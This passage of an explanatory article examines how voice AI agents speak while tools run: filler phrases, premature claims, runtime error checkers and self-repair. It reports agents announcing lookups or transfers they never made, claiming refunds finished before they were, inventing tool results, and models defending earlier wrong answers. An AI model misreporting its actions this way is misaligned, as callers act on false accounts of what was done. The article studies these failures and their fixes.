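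They also report a significant preference for ConvFill on the database task, where 12 people ranked it first and 5 ranked the large model first (p = 0.044). That test treats the two counts as coming from separate groups, although the same 18 people did all the ranking. For the email task, where the split was 11 to 7, the researchers used a test that accounts for this. The same test gives p ≈ 0.14 for the 12 to 5 split, so the preference could easily be due to chance.

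The email task had the longest waits and the most fillers, but not the clearest preference. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that fillers may help most with medium delays and start to annoy people when one follows another. They propose having the agent announce a longer wait once and then pause.

### Does visible effort make a wait more acceptable?

In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) offer a reason why "let me check" might make callers value a service more, as well as reassure them. In five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites, they compared sites that showed their work, for instance by listing the airlines they were searching, with sites that did not. People sometimes preferred a slower site that showed its effort to one that gave identical results at once. Buell and Norton propose that visible effort makes people feel the service has worked for them, so they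 value it more. Showing the effort did not have this benefit when the results were poor.

It is uncertain whether this carries over to speech. The loading icon in the virtual-reality study was also a sign of effort, and it had no significant effect. But the icon did not show what the character was doing, whereas the travel site listed the airlines it was searching. A filler like "I'm looking at the clinic's price list" is closer to the travel site's list because it names the task. Another difference is that Buell and Norton studied screens, which users can look away from during a wait, while a caller has to listen to the filler.

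If the effect does carry over, a caller who values an answer more because the agent seemed to work for it may also be less inclined to question it.

### How often fillers contradict the answer

Srinivas and colleagues measured how often a filler conflicted with the information that followed. They used a classifier that labels one sentence as supporting, contradicting or neutral towards another. A filler passed if it contradicted none of the background statements in the same turn. The non-contradiction score is the share of fillers that passed, calculated for each turn and then averaged.

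The hardest test was MultiWOZ, a set of long conversations about tasks such as booking restaurants and trains. Four of the speaking models scored 85.9%, 84.5%, 81.8% and 81.0%, so the classifier judged about one filler in six to contradict what followed. On short everyday conversations, the same four scored between 95.6% and 97.9%. The seven speaking models scored between 86.8% and 98.1% on two sets of single factual questions.

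Larger speaking models did better on most measures but tended to score lower on non-contradiction on MultiWOZ. This may be because they wrote more specific fillers, which are easier to contradict, though the researchers did not test this.

The one-in-six figure is an estimate of conflicts between sentences, and some of those conflicts may be harmless. In a sample reply from the study, the agent says "Let me look into what's available in the area" and then reports four Indian restaurants. A listener would hear no contradiction, but a classifier might flag one because the first statement implies that the search has yet to start and the second that it has finished. If an agent said "Tuesday should be no problem" and then reported that Tuesday was full, that would be a real error, but the score counts both cases the same way. The researchers also suspect that the classifier handles long conversations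 poorly.

GPT-4o also graded whole replies for faithfulness to the background statements, on a scale where 5 means no contradiction or unsupported claim and 2 means a clear error that would mislead the listener. On MultiWOZ, the same four models averaged between 4.55 and 4.74. This suggests that many of the conflicts were minor, but the average would also be 4.6 if about 13% of replies scored 2 and the rest scored 5.

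The classifier also misses some false fillers. "Most people pay about a hundred dollars" may be invented, but it passes if the background statement is about something else. A filler that agrees with a wrong background statement also passes. The classifier cannot test "let me check that", because the background statements contain facts for the caller but don't record whether a check took place.

### Is "let me check that" honest?

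Whether a filler phrase is true depends on how the system produces it. In NVIDIA's design, the software plays the phrase only after the model has generated a tool call, so the model has at least requested a lookup. GPT-Realtime-2 speaks before it calls the tool, so it may announce a lookup and then not make it.

Filler phrases are an even less reliable sign of work in progress when one model speaks and another does the work. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* warns that saying "I'm checking that" does not confirm that background work has started. It tells developers to have GPT‑Live request that work before giving an answer that depends on it, and to keep GPT‑Live from guessing the result in the meantime. ConvFill's background model always starts on the question, but the speaking model has no information about whether the background model is searching a database or answering from memory.

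One defence of the phrase is that people use it loosely themselves. Someone who says "let me see" may only be thinking, and few listeners would feel deceived. A caller who hears nothing for five seconds may think the call has failed or, as Maslych and colleagues note from earlier research, take the silence as a negative reply. A stock phrase that means "please wait" seems harmless by comparison, and it implies nothing about the answer.

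The case against filler phrases is stronger when the caller wants a fact. A caller who asks for a price and hears "let me check that" will reasonably assume that the next figure comes from the clinic's records. If the agent then says 120 dollars from memory, the phrase has made a guess sound like a checked answer. Without the phrase, the caller might have asked whether the agent was sure.

User ratings are unlikely to reveal this problem. In the virtual-reality study, the characters' replies took about 1.5 seconds to generate, and the software held them back to create the longer delays. The reply was already finished for most of the wait, but "Hmm, let's see" still made the characters seem quicker. A company that chooses fillers by customer satisfaction therefore has little reason to remove the false ones. It would have to compare recordings with the log of tool calls to find them.

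Even when a voice agent does start a lookup, saying "let me check" can mislead callers, who are likely to take the phrase as a reason to trust the answer that follows. The lookup may fail, or the speaking model may misreport the result, as Moshi often did when it had the correct document. None of these studies measured how much more people believe an answer after hearing the phrase.

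## What can an agent truthfully say while a tool call is running?

To handle a refund, an agent has to look something up and then change something, and what it can truthfully say differs at each stage. LiveKit's *Async Tools for Voice Agents*, a guide for developers, gives an example with a mock order system, where the tool takes about six seconds to verify the order and about eight more to issue the refund. The table shows a 42-dollar refund for order 1001, timed from when the agent sends the tool call.

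| Time | What has happened | True | Premature claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | The caller has asked for a refund | "You'd like a refund for order 1001." | "I'm starting the refund." |
| 0 s | The agent has sent the tool call | "I'm starting the refund." | "Your order qualifies." |
| 6 s | The tool has verified the order and begins to issue the refund | "Your order qualifies, and I'm putting the refund through." | "It's refunded." |
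| 14 s | The tool has returned a confirmation | "It's refunded. Your confirmation number is RF-1001." | "The money is in your account." |

"I'm starting the refund" is only loosely true at 0 seconds, because no money moves for another six seconds. A caller could think the company has already approved the refund. "I'm checking whether your order qualifies" would be more accurate.

The sentences in the last column all break a rule from *SayWhen* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026). An agent may report a fact only once its value is available, even if it already knows what kind of fact is coming. Three seconds into the call, the agent can expect the order system to return an amount, but it can't yet say "42 dollars". It also can't say "it's refunded" until the tool reports whether the refund succeeded.

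### Blocking and asynchronous calls

A blocking tool call pauses the model's reply until the tool returns. In the refund example, the caller hears about 14 seconds of silence and then one final sentence. An asynchronous call lets the model continue before the result arrives. OpenAI's *Async tool calling* suggests starting slow lookups early with such calls and answering other parts of the request in the meantime.

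Blocking can cause duplicate calls as well as silence. In LiveKit's framework, a blocking call does not appear in the model's conversation history while it runs, so the model tends to request it again. A repeated refund request could pay the caller twice. LiveKit's software therefore rejects a second refund call while the first is running. The check compares only the tools' names, so it would also reject a refund for a different order.

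A LiveKit tool becomes asynchronous when its code sends a first progress update. The language model receives the update as if it were the tool's result and puts it into words while the tool keeps running. Later updates wait until neither the caller nor the agent is speaking. For example, at six seconds the tool reports that the order is valid, that it totals 42 dollars, and that the payment is going through.

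The model rewords each update, so it can make an unfinished refund sound finished. To prevent this, LiveKit uses a template that labels every update as work in progress. A sample template in LiveKit's *Async tools* also includes an instruction not to summarise results that the update doesn't contain. The software can instead play a fixed line, such as "Still working on it", without involving the model. This prevents rewording but leaves the line out of the model's conversation history.

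A background update to GPT‑Live can also state what hasn't happened yet. A sample from OpenAI reads "Checking Thursday availability. No appointment has been booked." The second sentence lets the model answer truthfully if the caller asks whether the booking has gone through. Six seconds into the refund call, the equivalent update would be "Order verified. No refund has been issued yet."

Developers must also decide when the agent announces a finished result. Google's Gemini Live can announce it at once, wait for a pause or hold it until the user asks. Google Cloud recommends waiting or holding for most background tasks, because an immediate announcement can cut off an answer to another question. The *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes separate software that tracks each task and holds its result until a suitable moment.

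An agent can truthfully say "still working on it" only until the result arrives. In a developer's log in *AI Agent async tool calls causes a lot of LLM conversation messages*, a search result arrived after 2.0 seconds, but the agent said "Still looking for Alice" at 8.6 seconds and gave the result at 15.4 seconds.

### When speech and action come apart

The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) distinguishes between producing a tool call, sending it and finding out what happened. An agent can announce an action that failed at any of these steps, or one it never requested.

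In *Agent speaks the transfer announcement but never executes the transfer tool*, pkostadinov, a customer of the phone-agent platform Retell, reported that agents were telling callers to hold for a transfer that never came. The agents were supposed to look up a phone number and then call a transfer tool. Over six days, they never called the transfer tool in 153 of the 20,227 phone calls that included a number lookup (0.8%).

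Retell examined 16 earlier examples and found that the model had announced the transfer without requesting it. In 13 of them, Retell's software had put the conversation history in the wrong order. A "TRANSFER SUCCESSFUL" message from an earlier switch between AI agents appeared after the number lookup, as if the call had already been transferred. The customer could not reproduce the fault because its tests rebuilt the history in the correct order.

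The 0.8% is not a rate of false announcements. After fixing the history, Retell checked 152 calls that the same measure had flagged in a later week. The caller had hung up in 117 of them and had said something new in 23, and the lookup had failed to return a usable number in the other 12. Retell found no remaining case in which the agent finished the announcement, the call continued and the transfer silently failed.

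False announcements also occur in controlled tests. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) compared speech with tool records in 3,300 simulated calls to a bank's card service and found at least 27 clear mismatches across 10 of the 11 voice agents. In 14 of these, no tool record supported the agent's claim. Four claims contradicted a tool's result, and nine were premature or misstated the existing situation. One agent said it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but it had only placed the order. The count is a minimum because it includes only mismatches that an AI judge described when explaining why a call had failed.

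Callers have little chance of noticing a false statement. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up test of utility billing calls, the simulated caller considered its goal met in 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of them (54%) had failed. Not all of those failures involved a false statement, since an agent could also fail by leaving out a required figure or acting without consent. The simulated caller in *EVA-Bench* has instructions not to accept "I'll book that now" and to wait for an actual outcome, such as a confirmation code. A human caller could do the same, although an agent can invent a code.

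A tool call can also fail after the agent has announced success. If the agent says "It's refunded" at six seconds and the payment processor rejects the refund at twelve, the agent has to take back a statement the caller may already have acted on.

Sometimes the agent can't truthfully report either success or failure, such as when the connection drops after the processor issues the refund but before the confirmation arrives. OpenAI advises developers to have the agent say that the outcome is unclear, and to check whether the action already happened before trying again.

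An agent can also make the opposite error and report failure after a success. In *Tool call response not working*, sumitguha described an assistant that created the booking but then always said the request had failed, which might lead a caller to book twice. In another report, *GPT realtime fails to respond with function call response*, the tool finished in 5.3 seconds but the agent said only that it was still checking.

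The caller may also change the request while the tool is running. If the caller says "Actually, cancel that" at four seconds, the tool is still reading the order and can safely stop. At ten seconds it is issuing the refund, and stopping its code might not stop the payment. The agent can then truthfully say "I'll check whether I can still stop it," but it shouldn't say "I've cancelled it" until the payment system confirms the cancellation. LiveKit lets developers block cancellation while the refund is being issued, though its sample code doesn't.

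Interrupting the agent does not cancel a tool call that is already running. In LiveKit's framework, an interruption can discard the tool's result while the tool keeps running, so a caller could receive a refund without being told. OpenAI tells developers using GPT‑Live to track each version of a request, so that if a caller changes Friday to Thursday, the software ignores any result for Friday.

### Joi-Bench-Task

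He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Joi-Bench-Task*, tested how well five commercial voice agents keep track of running tasks. A simulated user spoke to each agent in 140 cases, 20 for each of seven conditions:

- In the four multi-task conditions, the user made five requests, with tools that took 60, 15, 5, 5 and 5 seconds. The user then changed nothing, asked to hear one result first, withdrew a request or added a sixth.
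- In the status condition, the user made one request that took 60 seconds and asked twice how it was going.
- In the two interruption conditions, the agent had a five-item report to read out, and the user broke in with a request to pause or a question.

The next table covers the multi-task conditions. For conditions in which the user changed a request, the first figure is the share of cases where the agent followed the change, and the second is the share where it reported every result still required.

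| System | No change: all results reported (%) | One result first (%) | Request withdrawn (%) | Request added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑Live | 90 | 80 / 85 | 40 / 90 | 75 / 55 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 85 | 95 / 80 | 90 / 80 | 100 / 75 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 85 | 10 / 75 | 95 / 85 | 95 / 65 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 80 | 35 / 60 | 85 / 65 | 100 / 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 60 | 75 / 40 | 90 / 50 | 100 / 50 |

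When users changed a request, GPT‑Live often reported a result they no longer wanted, while Gemini usually followed the change but lost track of other results. GPT-Realtime-1.5, the oldest model, handled changes best overall. It was the only one that ran its tools one at a time, which may have left it with less to track. The drawback was an average wait of 37 seconds before it started a tool, compared with 5 to 7 seconds for the others.

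He et al. report that the best agent's completion rate was only 55% when requests changed, lower than one would expect from the table. They appear to count a scenario as a success only if the agent reported all the required results under all three kinds of change.

The most direct evidence of premature claims comes from the recordings. After a request changed, Grok and Gemini sometimes announced invented results for other tools before those tools had finished. He and colleagues call this a recurring pattern but don't say how often it happened.

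The following table covers status questions and interrupted reports. An item counts as omitted if the agent never delivered it in full, before or after the interruption.

| System | Replied to status questions (%) | Resumed after a pause / question (%) | Items omitted after a pause / question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑Live | 92.5 | 100 / 90 | 0 / 7 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 100 | 80 / 30 | 8 / 61 |
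| GPT-Realtime-2 | 97.4 | 5 / 0 | 78 / 80 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 100 | 95 / 55 | 6 / 40 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 100 | 90 / 70 | 43 / 66 |

The high scores on status questions show only that the agents replied. An agent that said "almost done" five seconds into a 60-second task would get full credit.

An agent also needs to track which results the user has heard. When a user interrupts, their device may not have played all the audio it received, and an agent that counts the unplayed audio as heard will skip those results when it resumes. In the refund call, a caller who interrupts just before the confirmation number plays could miss it.

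With several tools running, the agents took an average of 18 to 51 seconds to start announcing a result after its tool had finished, so "I'm still checking" could be false for that long. Grok was slowest because its interface makes it wait for every result before announcing any.

### Rules in prompts and rules in code

OpenAI tells developers to have GPT‑Live wait for the background result before stating a price, confirming a booking or reporting that an action is complete. In the refund call, GPT‑Live could therefore state the amount after six seconds and say "It's refunded" after fourteen, if the background system passes on each result as it arrives.

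Putting this rule in a prompt makes the behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it. OpenAI's guide doesn't say how often GPT‑Live complies, but agents have broken other prompt rules in tests. He et al. told every agent to resume an interrupted report, but GPT-Realtime-2 did so in only 1 of 40 cases. In *VAmoS Bench*, the prompt required agents to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it. When callers demanded a replacement without a freeze, agents passed only 1 of 33 calls.

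Developers have reported similar trouble with tool calls. In *Realtime API Function Calls Not Triggering Despite Explicit System Prompt Instructions*, a hotel assistant built on an older OpenAI voice model skipped required lookups about half the time, despite instructions in its prompt not to make up information. When another developer tried a setting that forces the model to call tools, the model called every available tool in a loop, using invented data.

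Training can also discourage premature claims. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a reward system that checks what the model says against tool results. It penalises premature promises and never rewards the model for saying a task is done before it is. The published comparisons are between whole model releases, so they don't show how much this part of the training helped.

Code can enforce some rules regardless of what the model generates. Deepgram's *Hold a function call until the user’s turn is confirmed* describes a setting that delays an irreversible action until the system confirms the caller has finished speaking. If the caller continues with "no, wait", the software discards the function call without running it.

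In the utility test, code blocked access to customer accounts until the agent had verified the caller. Agents passed the check on access and disclosure in 99.0% of calls but made the required account changes correctly in 54.8%. These results don't fairly compare code with prompts, because the account changes were harder and an agent could pass the access check without ever trying to open an account.

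Code can also trigger a sentence when the event that makes it true occurs. In *Make the agent announce prior to calling the tool (functionality not available)*, vvgr001 wanted an agent to say "Let me check that for you" before every tool call and found that prompting could not guarantee it. Another developer suggested playing the line from inside the tool's own code. vvgr001 objected that the agent would then speak only after the call had begun. That order is better for truthfulness, as it is with the messages that NVIDIA's software plays after a tool call.

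The same method works for results. The software can wait for the payment system to report success before it sends "It's refunded" to the speaking model. But the model may still say this on its own before then. Meyer and colleagues point out a similar limit in their account check, where code that keeps the model from retrieving a customer's details cannot stop it from inventing them.

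## Can an error be caught or corrected while the agent is still speaking?

A false price can still get past prompts and code, but most voice agents write much faster than they speak, so the caller hears each word some time after the model writes it. During this delay, called the playback lag, software can find and remove an error. If the caller has already heard the error, the agent can correct it before it finishes speaking.

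### The race between checking and playback

Giga, a company that builds voice agents, checks replies while the agent is still speaking them. *Real-Time Hallucination Correction at Zero Latency Cost* (Dinne, Alluri and Maiti, 2026) gives rough planning figures. The language model takes about 600 ms to produce its first token and then about 75 tokens a second, so a 30-word reply is complete after about 1.1 seconds. Speaking that reply takes 10 to 12 seconds, and a reasoning model needs about three seconds to check a sentence.

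Checking every sentence before speaking it would delay every reply by about three seconds, although about 95% contain no error. Giga's software instead sends each finished sentence to the speech synthesiser and the checker at the same time.

The table applies these figures to a clinic reply of three ten-word sentences that takes 11 seconds to speak. It also assumes that the synthesiser takes 0.23 seconds to produce its first audio, which is the delay that *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), a technical tutorial, reports for one commercial product. After that delay, the product generated audio 10 to 20 times faster than playback. Times start when the language model begins work and exclude network delay.

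| Sentence | Text ready (s) | Check ends (s) | Caller hears it (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks for asking about becoming a new patient with us." | 0.8 | 3.8 | 1.0–4.7 |
| "The doctor will see you for about forty minutes altogether." | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.7–8.3 |
| "It costs 120 dollars, and you can pay by card." | 1.1 | 4.1 | 8.3–12.0 |

The price would reach the caller at about 9.1 seconds, five seconds after the check ends. The software can discard that audio and play a corrected sentence, so the caller never hears the wrong price.

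A short answer leaves no time to catch an error while the agent is still speaking. Dinne and colleagues give the example "Your copay is $0" (a copay is the part of a medical bill that the patient pays). The agent says this in under two seconds, but the check takes three, so the caller hears the whole answer before the check ends. The agent then has to add "Actually, let me correct that."

In the opening sentence, the software can stop an error only if

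seconds of speech before the error > checking time − synthesis delay

With these figures, the right-hand side is about 2.8 seconds, or seven to eight words. In one of Giga's own examples of a successful catch, the wrong amount follows "Your copay for specialist visits is", six words that take 2.0 to 2.4 seconds to say. If that sentence opened the reply, the caller would probably hear the amount just before the check ended.

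Replacing the error smoothly takes about another second, because the language model has to write a new sentence and the synthesiser has to start on it. The error would therefore have to come at least ten words into the reply to avoid a gap. Starting with "Let me check that for you" would give the checker about two extra seconds, but delay the answer by the same amount.

Some designs leave very little time between generating speech and playing it. Moshi, for example, generates its speech slice by slice as the conversation runs, so a checker could read almost nothing before the listener hears it.

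The checker also needs something to compare the sentence with. Giga's checker receives the new sentence, the recent conversation, and the agent's instructions, which include the company's reference information. It looks for statements that contradict the instructions, contradict something the agent said earlier, or appear in neither source. If the database has not yet returned the clinic's price, the checker can flag "120 dollars" as invented but cannot supply the correct price, "180 dollars". The best replacement at that point is "I'm still looking up the price."

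### How well does checking work?

Dinne and colleagues report that, across 1.2 million turns of live conversation, the share of turns with an error fell from 4–5% to under 1%, with a false-positive rate below 0.3%. These are a vendor's figures for its own product.

They do not separate errors that the software removed before the caller heard them from errors that the caller heard and the agent then corrected. The share of turns in which a caller heard something false could therefore be from about 1% to nearly 5%.

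The checker also seems to find a smaller share of errors on live calls than in Giga's internal tests, where the reasoning model found 94% to 97%. In live use, it caught errors in 3% to 4% of turns and missed them in about 1%, so it found only 75% to 80%. The true share may be lower, because Dinne and colleagues count only the errors that the checker or human reviewers found, and they acknowledge that they don't know how many escaped both. Detection also gets worse in long calls, because the software summarises older turns and can lose facts from early in the conversation.

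If the 0.3% false-positive rate is a share of all turns, the software could also have replaced or withdrawn a correct statement in up to 3,600 of them.

Giga first tried a small classifier as its checker, which would have been faster. It caught obvious inventions, such as a made-up phone number, but struggled with sentences that resembled the instructions. For example, an agent's offer to help with a subscription refund shares most of its important words with the instruction "We do not offer refunds on subscription plans." Recognizing the contradiction requires some reasoning, which is why the check takes three seconds.

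Corrections also had a side effect. When the checker finds an error, the software gives the language model a note about what was wrong. In early trials these notes stayed in the conversation, and the agent hedged about twice as often as normal in later turns, with phrases such as "I believe" and "If I'm not mistaken". The software now deletes each note after one repair.

There is independent work on the method, but apparently not on this use of it. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a checker that reads a text model's output sentence by sentence while the model is still writing. Checking by sentence is a compromise, because a check on the whole response comes too late to stop the user seeing the start of it, and a check on every token has to judge fragments and gives unstable results. But SentGuard looks for eight categories of harmful content rather than factual errors, and its users read the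 output instead of hearing it.

OpenAI also checks ChatGPT's voice conversations as they happen. According to its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), software monitors both what the user says and what the model generates. If it detects potentially unsafe content, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. This shows that a company can interrupt a full-duplex model in a product with many users. The card does not describe any check for factual mistakes, such as wrong prices. Such a check would need a record to compare each statement with.

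### How people correct themselves

Once the caller has heard an error, the agent has to repair it aloud, as people often do. Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, analysed 959 spontaneous repairs. Levelt (1984) explains that they came from 53 people who described patterns of coloured dots and made about one repair for every three patterns. One speaker, quoted in Levelt's *Spontaneous Self-Repairs in Speech*, said "right of pink is a black, er a blue point".

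This repair has the usual three parts: an error ("a black"), an editing phrase ("er") and a replacement ("a blue point"). The clinic's agent could correct a price in the same way by saying, "A first visit costs 120, sorry, 180 dollars."

Levelt found that speakers stop promptly when they notice a problem, although they tend to finish a word that is itself correct. They are better at noticing problems towards the end of a phrase. *Theories of monitoring and the timing of repairs in spontaneous speech* later examined 1,525 repairs by 61 callers to a radio talk show. Many replacements followed the interruption sooner than any existing theory predicted. This suggests that people can plan a correction while they are still talking, so they may not always stop as soon as they notice a problem. A voice agent with a separate checker similarly keeps speaking while other software looks for errors.

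Levelt and Cutler (1983) point out in *Prosodic marking in speech repair* that a speaker correcting an error must make clear that something was wrong, where the fault was and how to correct it. People can make the correction clearer by giving the replacement a noticeably different intonation. If an agent says only "Actually, let me correct that", the caller learns that something was wrong but not what. "Actually, it's 180 dollars, not 120" also identifies the mistake and replaces it. If the agent adds only "180 dollars", the caller has two prices and may think both apply.

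### A quick opening with a stronger model behind it

Mai and Liang (2026), in *RelayS2S*, designed a system on the assumption that some of the opening words it drafts will be wrong. When the user stops speaking, a small speech model with a 0.5-billion-parameter language component drafts the first five words of a reply, and a verifier checks them. If the verifier accepts the words, the synthesiser starts speaking them while a stronger model, such as GPT-4.1, writes the rest. If it rejects them, the system works like an ordinary cascade, and the stronger model writes the whole reply.

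The verifier adds only about 10 ms because it reuses calculations that the small model has already made. For each token, it uses the model's internal state and three measures of confidence: how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, the probability of the chosen token, and that token's lead over the runner-up. It combines these into a score from 0 to 1 and accepts the opening if the score is at least 0.5.

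The stronger model receives the accepted words with a warning that the user has already heard them and that the system cannot take them back. It is told to continue smoothly if the opening is sound, and to repair it if it contains a factual error or doesn't fit the conversation. It can do this with a phrase such as "wait, I mean" or by turning naturally to the right answer.

Five words take about two seconds to say, which is usually enough time for the stronger model to start its part. The table shows how the length of the opening affects reply quality with GPT-4.1. A reply counts as low quality if an AI judge gave it 3 or less out of 5. Without a drafted opening, GPT-4.1 gave low-quality replies 9.8% of the time.

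| Length of opening | Openings accepted (%) | Low-quality replies, every opening spoken (%) | Low-quality replies, with verifier (%) | Accepted openings followed by a gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 87.2 | 10.9 | 9.8 | 27.5 |
| 5 words | 70.7 | 14.3 | 10.9 | 1.9 |
| 7 words | 60.8 | 16.6 | 10.5 | 0.5 |

With a three-word opening, GPT-4.1 was late more than a quarter of the time, but a longer opening gives the small model more chances to say something that the stronger one has to work around. Without the verifier, lengthening the opening from three words to seven raises the low-quality rate by almost six percentage points. KAME has no such verifier.

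The main test used 2,000 turns of real recorded speech. Human annotators judged 17.5% of the five-word drafts unsound. The verifier rejected most of these but let 76 through, or 5.4% of the 1,414 drafts it accepted. In 48 of the 76 cases (63.2%), the complete reply was still acceptable. In the other 28, or 1.4% of all turns, the complete reply was poor too.

The verifier also rejected 312 sound openings, more than the 274 unsound ones it stopped. Rejecting a sound opening delayed the reply but did not reduce accuracy. Even with these delays, the average wait for the first five words of text fell from 748 to 269 ms. A stricter threshold of 0.75 would have stopped 98.6% of the unsound openings, leaving about five, but it would have sent 77% of turns back to the slower cascade.

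The 63.2% recovery rate is the share of replies that the AI judge rated acceptable, not the share in which the agent corrected itself aloud. An awkward but harmless opening might need no correction. The judge also missed 17% of the replies that a panel of people considered low quality, so some of the 48 replies it accepted may not have recovered. Because the rate is based on only 76 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 73%.

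The labels behind the 5.4% record whether an opening is a sensible way to begin, so the figure is not a rate of false statements. Many five-word openings state no fact. The published labelling rules, written for the AI models that labelled the training data, count an explicit factual error as unsound. "The Eiffel Tower, built in 1923," fails, while "The Eiffel Tower, built in" passes because it has not yet given a date. An opening can also fail by agreeing with something the user never said, misreading the request or refusing a harmless one.

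One of these drafts could contain the clinic's false price, "A first visit costs 120". The sentence fits the question and reads naturally, and the small model might be confident about it. The verifier has no price list to check it against, and GPT-4.1 could not correct it until the lookup returned. GPT-4.1's first words arrived a median of about one second before the opening finished playing, but in the freight-call test by Popoca Moran and colleagues, one tool call added about that much delay. The agent would often have to pause after "120" or continue without the record.

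Mai and Liang did not test the system with listeners, so nobody knows how its repairs sound or whether people follow them. They warn against using it for medical, legal or mental-health conversations without further safeguards. They suggest, as one safeguard, limiting the small model to openings with no real content. This would rule out "A first visit costs 120", but the caller would get little more than a filler phrase.

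### Why a model may defend its mistake

RelayS2S depends on the stronger model contradicting words the agent has just spoken, but language models tend to stay consistent with what they have already generated.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked two early chat models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, yes/no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether 9,677 is a prime number. The models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before working anything out. They were often wrong, and then invented reasons to support the wrong answer. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685.

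When Zhang and colleagues asked in a new conversation about a false reason a model had given for a wrong answer, GPT-4 recognised that it was false 87% of the time, and ChatGPT 67%. The models could often tell that the reason was wrong but gave it anyway because it supported their first word, which the researchers call snowballing. A voice agent would make the same mistake if it wrongly said "Yes, the first visit is free" and then gave a false reason why.

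Those models are now far out of date, but newer ones still show the pattern. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the individual claims in long factual answers from open models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous one was. The ratio rose with model size to 1.71. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but an error was a stronger sign that another would follow.

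Errors could come in runs because some topics are harder, without one error causing the next. Chakrabarti therefore repeated the comparison using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. In another experiment, a stronger model's probabilities guided the choice of words wherever the two models disagreed sharply. The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%, which is better evidence that early errors help cause later ones.

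Chakrabarti also found that a model's uncertainty rises at the first false claim and drops back within about one token, so a checker that relies only on the model's confidence is less likely to detect the false claims that follow. Giga's checker avoids this weakness by comparing the sentence itself with other information.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail to correct themselves because they don't know the answer or because the mistake appears in their own reply. The test placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. For example, a model might read "The answer is 3" from a user asking about 1 + 1, or find that it had apparently just said so itself. Tsui measured the difference as

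blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

If a model reached the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error was the user's, but in 28 of 100 when the error was its own, it would have a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models that do not reason before answering was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

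The models' training data probably explains much of this. Most of the example conversations used to train such models contain no corrections, whereas examples written by reasoning models contain many. Training one model further on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced its blind spot by 76%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no training. An editing phrase may therefore help the model as well as the listener. When Giga's software inserts "Actually, let me correct that", it warns the caller and gives the language model a sentence that only a correction can sensibly follow. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes spoken repairs more reliable.

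Tsui planted most of the errors, some of them very simple. When the test used mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, even when the mistakes were presented as a user's. Encouraging a model to correct itself may therefore not be enough for most real mistakes, and the model needs new information such as the clinic's record.

Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a maths solution, had another model insert a mistake, and then let the original model continue. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems.

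| Model | Without an inserted mistake (%) | After an inserted mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model | 96.4 | 89.3 |
| QwQ 32B Preview, a reasoning model | 95.2 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 |
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 |

All seven models sometimes recovered, but the reasoning models did so far more often, and the smallest models rarely did. This is a problem for the many voice agents that use small, fast models to speak.

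A correction can also come after the agent has used the wrong figure. In one problem, an employee earns 1.2 times her normal rate of 10 dollars for overtime. Llama's solution uses 1.5, calculates an overtime rate of 15 dollars, and only then gives the correct multiplier of 1.2. A listener would have heard two wrong numbers before the right one. Llama could find the right number in the question, whereas the clinic's price is not in the conversation until the database returns it.

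Training may give voice agents little practice at catching or correcting errors while they speak. In *SALMONN-duo*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prepared training examples by checking which questions their speaking model could already answer. For questions it couldn't answer, the examples have the model ask a background model for help and say a filler phrase. This is a sensible way to prevent errors, but it doesn't teach the model what to do after it has stated a wrong answer.

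### Keeping track of what the caller heard

A voice agent can choose the right way to correct an error only if it tracks which words the caller has heard. The software can silently replace a wrong price, such as "120 dollars", before the caller hears it, and an apology at that point would only cause confusion. Once the caller has heard the price, a silent replacement no longer corrects the error.

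The server's record of the conversation does not by itself show how much of a reply the caller has heard, because it usually contains the full text while the caller is still listening to the first sentence. *PACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an error this can cause when a caller interrupts. An agent offers an appointment at 10 am and then generates a change to 2 pm. The caller hears only the first offer and says "OK", but the server treats this as agreement to the second, and the agent books 2 pm even though every part of the system, from the speech recogniser to the booking tool, has worked correctly.

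An interruption can also keep the caller from hearing a correction. Suppose the agent generates "A first visit costs 120 dollars. Sorry, it's 180," and the caller interrupts after the first sentence to say "Great, book it." If the record of the call contains both sentences, nothing in it indicates that the correction needs repeating, and the caller arrives expecting to pay 120 dollars.

Stopping the audio is not enough, because the unheard words stay in the model's input. In PACE, the caller's device keeps reporting how much of the audio it has played. When the caller starts to speak, the server records how much has played, cancels the rest of the reply and removes the unheard part from the model's input. It holds back the caller's new words until this is done, so the model never processes them with the wrong history.

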